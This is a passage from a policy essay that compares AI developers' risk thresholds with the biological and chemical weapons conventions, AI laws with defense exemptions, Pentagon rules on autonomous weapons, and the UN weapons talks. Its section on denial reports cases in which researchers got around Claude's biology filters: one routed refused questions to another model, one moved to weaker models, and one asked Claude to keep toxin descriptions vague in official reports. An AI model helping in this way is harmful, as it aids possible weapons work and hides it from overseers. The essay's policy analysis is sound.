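| OpenAI, Critical | Help create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without people | Experts, in the case of a new threat |
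| Google, tracked level | Give uplift that creates a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Google, critical level | Give uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |

None of these thresholds now mentions a state. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The current text instead refers to a "well-resourced team", which a footnote describes as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A small state could assemble such a team, but so could a rich sect. Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had both money and trained scientists.

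The companies mention states when they write about security. Google expects that a model good at cyberattacks might interest "well-resourced state actors". For biological and chemical weapons, it expects the people who would gain most from a model to lack the means to steal it, so it recommends a security level designed with non-state attackers in mind. Anthropic is more demanding about novel weapons, recommending safeguards that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. It also wanted its testing of the filters for these weapons to keep it ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams".

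Under company risk thresholds, a state is an outsider that either steals the model or uses it under a false name, and it makes no commitments. If its scientists get the model's help anyway, they have at most broken the developer's terms of service.

The companies also decide which institutions to treat as outsiders. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which makes sense for vaccine research, and a friendly government's biodefense laboratory would be an obvious candidate for an exemption. The threshold would not help anyone judge whether that laboratory had moved from defense to weapons.

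### Denial in practice

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the best available evidence on how denial works against state-backed scientists. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and did not claim the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to handle the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the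 operator returned within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The conversation took place on Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on its better ones would have stopped it. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. Denial worked roughly as intended here, since the researcher got some help, but much less than the best model could have given.

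The filters did little in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, with its central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filters let it through. They also let through most of the work in two state-supported projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. In one of the toxin projects, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

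In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts because the users were evading its restrictions on access from their region. The research itself did not clearly break any of the company's rules. A laboratory doing the same work in a country that Anthropic serves might have kept its account.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defense, reviewed the report before publication and saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work in these cases (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Klein's position fits the evidence better, because when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of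 them ordinary civilian science.

### How much a program with its own scientists would lose

Weber wants companies to deny their best models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says still develop banned biological weapons. How much this would slow those weapons programs depends on what they lack.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that substitutes for one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts in the world. If a program needs such an expert and cannot recruit one, denying it the model might stop the project.

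A program that already has the specialists would mostly lose time if it were denied the best AI model. For example, a five-year project might spend one year on reading, planning, analysis and writing, and four in the laboratory. If the best model halves the desk work, it saves six months. If an inferior model that the scientists can get anyway saves three months, denying them the best one delays the project by three months. These numbers are made up, and a model that suggested much better experiments would also shorten the laboratory work. But the example shows why the help that Anthropic saw its users getting, in drafting and data analysis, would not decide whether an established program succeeds.

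Denying AI help to state weapons programs also depends on every supplier of capable models taking part, because a state can otherwise use open-weight models or a company with looser filters. Google allows itself to count such alternatives in favor of releasing a model, since the release adds little risk if other companies' public models already offer similar help with few safeguards. That is reasonable for each company individually, but it means that one careless supplier weakens the case for caution at the others.

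The companies also change their own limits. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its top model blocks by about 85 percent because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, but it kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The same month, Anthropic reported that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would have had great difficulty finding it out.

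### Biopreparat

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention directly prohibits states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and became one of its three official custodians.

At about the same time, the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons program in history. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes how, in the early 1970s, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug maker. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider program, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

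Most of Biopreparat's scientists did not know its real purpose, and thousands believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after promotion into an inner circle. Anthropic uses this history as a warning about its users. A scientist in such a program today could describe the work to Claude honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

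The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to detect violations. When diplomats negotiated it around 1971, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions under the treaty's consultation clause, but the process ended after the Soviet government repeated its explanation.

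Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons program after he defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in 1991 their experts visited several Soviet sites. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and ordered an end to it. He also agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years, before Western experts had seen the main military laboratories.

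### The protocol of 2001

States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the 2001 draft, they would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them, and allowed investigations when another state suspected a breach. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and negotiations collapsed by the end of the year. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a state determined to cheat, and would expose secrets of U.S. biodefense work and drug companies.

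Biological weapons programs can be hard to detect. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a state can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a frozen sample. Still, inspectors with enough access have found biological programs. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported many tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the UN had this access because Iraq had lost a war, and no state has voluntarily accepted anything like it.

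The American worry about secrets was partly a worry about scrutiny. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading anthrax. The agency said it needed to understand the threat. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed the work, since the ban in Article I depends on a project's purpose, and a state's purpose is hard for outsiders to judge.

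Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments are supposed to report each year on their relevant laboratories, but many do not. A support unit of about four people in Geneva collects the reports. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

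### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to declare any chemical weapons it has and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and employs about 500 people. They also inspect ordinary chemical factories whose products could be used to make chemical weapons. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has.

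Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in Kentucky on July 7, 2023. This was more than a decade late, but no company has yet had to achieve anything comparable under its safety framework. This kind of task also suits inspectors best, because shells are easy to count and two countries that wanted to be rid of old weapons held most of the stock.

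Syria was a much harder case. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the convention a few weeks later, under threat of American air strikes and pressure from Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried them away for destruction. Inspectors soon noticed gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly.

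The attacks continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The OPCW's members created a new team to identify attackers, and it blamed the Syrian air force for several more attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organization, the first time they had done this to any country. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have had links to chemical weapons, about four times as many as Syria had declared.

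Inspectors therefore failed to find the hidden part of the arsenal before Syria used it. They did establish afterwards who was responsible, even though Syria denied responsibility and had Russia's protection on the Security Council. In another case, Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

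### What each instrument supplies

To restrain a government, a rule has to place a duty on it and define what counts as a breach. Someone also has to be able to detect a breach and impose consequences for it. The three instruments differ on all four points.

| | Company threshold | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the state | None | Never to develop, make or keep the weapons | The same, and never to use them |
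| What counts as a breach | The developer continues without its promised safeguards | Agents or toxins with no peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals for a banned purpose, or a false declaration |
| Detection | The developer's own tests and monitoring | Intelligence agencies, defectors, incomplete annual reports | Declarations, inspections, investigations after an attack |
| Consequences | Stronger safeguards or a delay; a ban for customers it catches | Complaint to the Security Council | Loss of voting rights; referral to the Security Council |

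Each convention also requires its members to ban the weapons in domestic law, and those laws apply to companies. An American developer that knowingly helped a foreign weapons program, for example, would be committing a crime. A company's risk threshold cannot bind a government.

Both treaties also define a breach by purpose, so they did not need rewriting when new technology arrived. Chlorine is a legal industrial chemical, but a state that drops barrels of it on a town violates the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI models are just as versatile, so a similar definition would probably suit them. The drawback is that honest observers can disagree about hard cases. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty with the military institute's grant application, because the material it could read did not establish the purpose of the work.

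AI developers are strongest on detection, which is the weakest part of the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic points out that AI companies now see things that governments and international bodies do not. The researcher who was vague with the authorities about the toxins had discussed the work with Claude, and no inspector under the convention could have seen that exchange. But a developer can see such exchanges only on its own commercial service.

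### Whether an unverified red line would be empty

Defenders of company thresholds can cite Biopreparat against the red lines campaign. They can argue that a binding treaty without inspections did not stop the Soviet Union, and that an agreement not to use AI in weapons programs would do no better because software is easier to hide than a factory. They can add that such an agreement would be a pledge like a company's but would take years longer to write.

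Nobody should rely on an unverified ban to stop a government that has already decided to cheat, and verification would be at least as hard as it is for nuclear command software. A red line would add little if it only repeated that states may not use AI to make weapons they are already forbidden to make. Unverified promises sometimes hold without a treaty. Richard Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, three years before states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It seems to have mattered that his government saw little use for the weapons.

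Even so, the ban made a difference in the Soviet case. Because the program was illegal, Soviet leaders had to disguise it, compartmentalize it and lie to their own scientists. When Pasechnik defected, he could report a violation, and two governments could confront Gorbachev with it. Without the convention, Pasechnik would have been describing a lawful weapons program, like the one the United States ran more or less openly until 1969, and Yeltsin would have had no violation to admit. The gain was modest and came very late, and some of the weapons work may have continued afterward. A company threshold could not have produced even this gain, because no state would have been violating it.

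The objection supports verification more than it supports thresholds. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. Software could compare a country's declarations with its imports and scientific papers, much as the inspectors in Iraq did by hand, but it could not make a government hand over accurate records or open a military laboratory.

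A red line on AI could help here if it required states to declare the AI systems their biodefense laboratories use, keep records of that use, and let a small international team inspect samples of those records. States could still cheat, but a false declaration would itself be a breach, as it is for chemical weapons, and would be much easier to prove than a hidden purpose.

States could also agree on where developers should report their findings. Anthropic chose which authorities and affected companies to tell, and did not publicly name the countries. That was defensible, given its doubts about the scientists' intentions. But a government accused by an American company can easily dismiss the accusation as partisan, especially when the company cannot see what its own government's laboratories do with its models on secret networks.

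## Defense exemptions in AI law and rules for a government's own forces

Supporters of company thresholds can respond to the weapons cases by arguing that thresholds written into law would apply to governments too. The European Union, California and New York have already passed laws that require AI developers to assess severe risks and to answer for how they manage them. Lawmakers there also had to decide how to handle cases where the customer is an army or an intelligence agency.

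### The European Union and the Council of Europe

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code of practice published in July 2025, but most of the large developers signed it to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires them to write and follow a safety framework.

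Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". It also does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor as well as the army that hired it. That phrase is probably a response to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telecom companies hand over data to intelligence agencies. The wording makes a similar ruling on AI less likely.

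The exemption covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells a chatbot across Europe and the French army buys it for planning, the army's use is outside the Act, but the developer keeps all its duties for the chatbot because it also sells it to civilians. A separate system built only for the army is outside the Act too, but according to the Act's preamble, it is covered if the army lends it to the police. The Act does not cover a model that an American developer delivers only to the Pentagon, because the model never reaches the European market.

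The Act does bind governments in civilian matters. Its ban on social scoring applies to public authorities, so it is one of the few items on the Global Call's list that are already binding law for some states. But each member state decides whether to fine its own authorities, and an intelligence service that scored citizens for national security reasons would be exempt.

The EU had good reasons for an exemption. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. That argument is fairly strong for armies, which are already bound by the laws of war, though those laws do not require anyone to report an AI failure. It is much weaker for intelligence services, which may use AI on the same citizens the Act protects. The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only military systems, and negotiators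 later added national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires each party to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and it leaves the parties some choice about how to deal with private companies. Under Article 3, matters "relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the convention. A party also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it acts consistently with international law and respects its democratic institutions.

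The convention therefore imposes no direct duty on developers, and a government can exempt its intelligence services. The understanding about international law adds little, since that law already binds governments. A conference of the parties reviews how the convention is working, but no court enforces it, and a party can withdraw on a few months' notice.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning company thresholds into law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its thresholds. It must also publish a report on each new model, tell a state office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send that office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The state's attorney general can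 seek up to $1 million per violation.

The developer still chooses the thresholds and can change them at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its commitments but not for weakening them, and the $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size.

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's framework need not address the possibility that the Pentagon will lawfully use the model to kill people. Any-lawful-use clauses set the same boundary, and the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. The exclusion covers only the US government, so it does not apply when a developer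 sells to the British army.

California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the Pentagon can in effect negotiate exemptions. Google must reportedly adjust its safety filters when the Pentagon asks. If the Pentagon asked a company with such a contract to remove a filter promised in the developer's framework, the company could probably do so without violating the law.

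Secrecy weakens the remaining requirements, because a developer may redact its public reports to protect national security. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years, but it could redact almost all of a report on a model for classified networks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, including in its definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusion for federal activity. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

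Legislators in California and New York gave up less than it seems with these exemptions, because the Constitution does not let a state regulate the federal government's operations. A state could at most regulate the company, and even that power is insecure because Congress can override state law. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

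### The federal order and the industry accord of September 2026

Congress has the power that the states lack, but the federal government has mostly preferred voluntary measures. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026), but nobody reviews what the government does with the models afterwards.

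The accord on "super intelligence" that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 has a similar gap. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
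- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems

All four are inside the company or report to it. The listed risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems "in unintended ways". A cyberattack that the military orders is intended, so it would not count. An outside auditor would also have trouble auditing a model in a classified deployment.

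Trump called the accord morally binding, but a signatory that ignored it would break no law. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

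The executive order that Trump signed the same day is mostly about vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the new term keeps the existing legal definition for now, and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order therefore does not change the Pentagon's agreements with its suppliers. The one part that could have serious effects gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress replaced it, the scope of any law that borrows the statutory definition would change.

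| Instrument | Main duty of a developer | When the customer is a military or intelligence service | Who checks | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the largest models and reduce severe risks | Exclusively military or security uses are outside | The Commission's AI Office | The EU's Parliament and member governments |
| Council of Europe convention | None directly | Defense is outside; each party may leave out national security | Conference of the parties | The parties; any of them can leave |
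| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Lawful federal activity is outside; federal contracts prevail in a strict conflict | State attorney general | State legislature; Congress can override |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Lawful federal activity is outside | State attorney general and a new state office | State legislature; Congress can override |
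| September 2026 accord | Four layers of controls and audits | No reported term | Auditors and board members | The signatories |

A developer can face heavier duties under these instruments, but none of them gives a regulator power over what a military does with a model. A government that wants to limit its own forces has to write rules for them, and the United States has written several.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

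The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", on which OpenAI's weapons clause is based.

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone swarm that searches an area for two hours and destroys any enemy radar it finds. The swarm is an autonomous weapon because the operator would choose the area and the type of target but not the individual radars. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve it before development starts, after checking, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that there are plans for realistic testing. A second panel at the same level must approve it before any unit receives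 it, and lawyers review it at both stages.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, except for the legal part, in cases of urgent military need. In a war, the Air Force would have a good chance of getting a waiver for the swarm.

The Pentagon's case for a flexible standard is reasonable. A ship under attack may have seconds to respond, and requiring a person to approve every shot would leave it unable to defend itself. The right amount of human judgment also differs between a mine-hunting robot and a drone over a city. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. An official who approved the swarm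 would be hard to fault under such a loose standard.

The officials who check compliance all work for the Pentagon. Congress added some outside scrutiny in its annual defense laws. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report to them periodically through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can object to a change, but the Pentagon does not need their approval to make it.

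### The October 2024 framework for national security

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the White House published a framework of rules with it. The framework reached beyond the Pentagon to the intelligence agencies and others that use AI in national security systems. It also did what no company has been able to do with a government customer, and listed uses that were simply forbidden. Besides a rule on nuclear launch decisions, agencies could not use AI to:

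- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis that rested only on AI output without adequately warning the reader

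Agencies could use AI for a longer list of "high-impact" purposes with safeguards, such as testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard in writing if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to keep inventories of these uses and have officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties oversee them.

The ban on untested casualty estimates is much closer to how armies use AI than a ban on fully autonomous weapons is, because it would cover software that advises a person who then approves the strike. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers such software. The framework was weaker on surveillance, since an agency could monitor a large population with AI as long as it had some reason other than people's use of their rights.

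It is unclear how much of the framework agencies still follow. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025. This did not automatically revoke the memorandum or the framework, which were separate documents. But the order had called for the memorandum, and three days later Trump told officials to review actions taken under the order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his policy. Hegseth's January 2026 demand for any-lawful-use terms is also hard to reconcile with a list of forbidden uses, although the Pentagon could in principle accept the list for itself while refusing to take one from a supplier.

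A president can replace an executive framework for military and intelligence AI without a legislative vote, and national security memoranda are often secret. The public can at least read the current version of OpenAI's usage policy.

### The 2027 defense authorization bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set Pentagon policy, and the bill for 2027 could write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft.

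The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spelled out part of what it requires. People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it must give its controllers adequate data and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

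A record of the radar-hunting swarm's target choices would probably be easy to provide, but supervision would be harder. An enemy with radars also has jammers, and commanders want autonomy mainly because the link to the operator may fail. If "supervision" means that someone can stop the attack at any moment, the swarm could not operate once the enemy jammed it. The Pentagon would have a strong interest in a much less demanding reading, under which the operator only has to have been able to stop the attack while the link lasted.

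Some of the target records are the kind of evidence investigators would have wanted after the Minab school strike, if AI did play a part in it. The bill gives the testing office more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, and the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those that other Democratic senators proposed. Surveillance of Americans was one of the two issues over which Anthropic lost its contract, and the bill does less about it than about weapons.

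The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the full House had passed a bill by late July, according to Ioanes (2026) in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and a provision that appears in only one version can be dropped. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that both versions reflect an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but that the House is friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid.

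Lobbying continued into the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on October 6. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong limits on military AI in the final bill. POGO, a group that monitors government, described the bill as "almost done". The AI provisions therefore appear to still be proposals at the start of December 2026. Presidents have usually signed the annual act in the second half of December.

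### What domestic rules add to a contract

| Rule | Who must obey | Who can waive or repeal it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The armed services and the rest of the Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review; the Pentagon can rewrite the directive | Senior Pentagon officials; Congress receives reports |
| October 2024 framework | Agencies that use AI in national security systems | Agency AI officers could waive some safeguards; the president can withdraw it | The agencies' own AI, privacy and civil liberties officials |
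| Senate text for the 2027 bill | The Pentagon | Only Congress could repeal it | The Pentagon's testing office; Congress |

All three rules apply to the user of a model, so they reach further than any supplier can. The radar-hunting swarm would need the same approval whether it ran on Gemini, a downloaded copy of Llama or software that the Air Force wrote itself. The rules also apply on classified networks, because the officials who enforce them have clearances. A commander who fielded the swarm without approval would be disobeying the department, which can end a career, whereas violating Anthropic's terms would mostly cause a contract dispute.

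A statute would also strengthen the contracts. OpenAI's weapons clause applies wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If Congress required more human control, the Pentagon would have to comply regardless of what OpenAI had negotiated, and so would the US military customers of every other supplier.

Directives and presidential frameworks are much less secure. One official can quickly rewrite the Pentagon's directive, as Google's executives could with their weapons pledge. But the directive has survived since 2012 under three presidents from both parties, whereas Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The Pentagon's own officers need a settled procedure for deciding what they may build, which probably protects the directive more than any legal barrier does. The directive is also easy to comply with because it forbids so little.

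Courts rarely provide a check, because a directive generally gives outsiders no right to sue and a person who suspects secret surveillance has to show that it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The remaining check is Congress, which controls the money and can demand documents, but the wait for the Minab report showed how slow it can be.

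Even a perfect American statute would bind only American forces. Senators who vote to limit the Pentagon will want to know what Russia and China are doing, and they cannot learn that from a domestic law.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980. States add protocols to the convention, each covering one category of weapon. One of its five protocols banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so there is a precedent for banning a weapon in advance.

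In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The Dutch chair circulated a text and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026.

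Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks on an AI weapons treaty in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A UN resolution on October 29 received votes from 163 countries, a sign of broad support for international controls (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

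The conference that had to decide met from November 16 to Saturday, November 21, a day longer than planned. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at the end Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they aim to finish by 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

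Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", but said the glass could be half full or half empty. Campaigners called the mandate watered down and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The optimistic view has some merit, because the states now have an agreed list of elements and a date. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so the states that objected to a verb in November can also veto any clause until 2028.

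The UN talks have produced less than the United States has. Directive 3000.09 allows waivers, but it governs existing weapons, while the UN mandate only requires the parties to meet. If the parties adopt a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it, and any of them will be able to leave on a year's notice. The convention also has no inspectors.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating separately, as Canada and Norway did. They led the talks that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks had failed to ban either. More than 100 states joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China, which have the most advanced military AI, joined neither. In 2025 five European states on or near Russia's border decided to leave the landmine treaty, which requires only six months' notice. They did so openly, through their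 parliaments, and had to defend the decision to the other members.

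## Refusal by several suppliers, and who should set the limits

A treaty on autonomous weapons needs the consent of the states it would restrict, and several of them are withholding it. The best argument for company limits is that they do not need that consent. Only a few firms make the strongest models, so if all of them refused the same use, a government that wanted it would have to give it up or use a weaker model. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 gave the other suppliers a chance to refuse too.

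### The suppliers that agreed

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to put its Grok model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was then the only advanced model. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Pentagon officials were also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI, and insisted that both accept the same standard.

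OpenAI signed four days later, although Sam Altman had just said that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Firms can agree on what AI should not do without refusing together, as happened here because OpenAI thought it could accept the clause and protect the limits by other means.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on networks classified secret or higher "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts.

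Little else is public about the terms for the companies other than OpenAI and Google. In July, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether all eight had accepted the same language, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

The eight companies offered less choice of models than their number suggests. Emil Michael described a mix of open-source providers, proprietary model companies, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and xAI competed directly with Anthropic for the strongest proprietary models.

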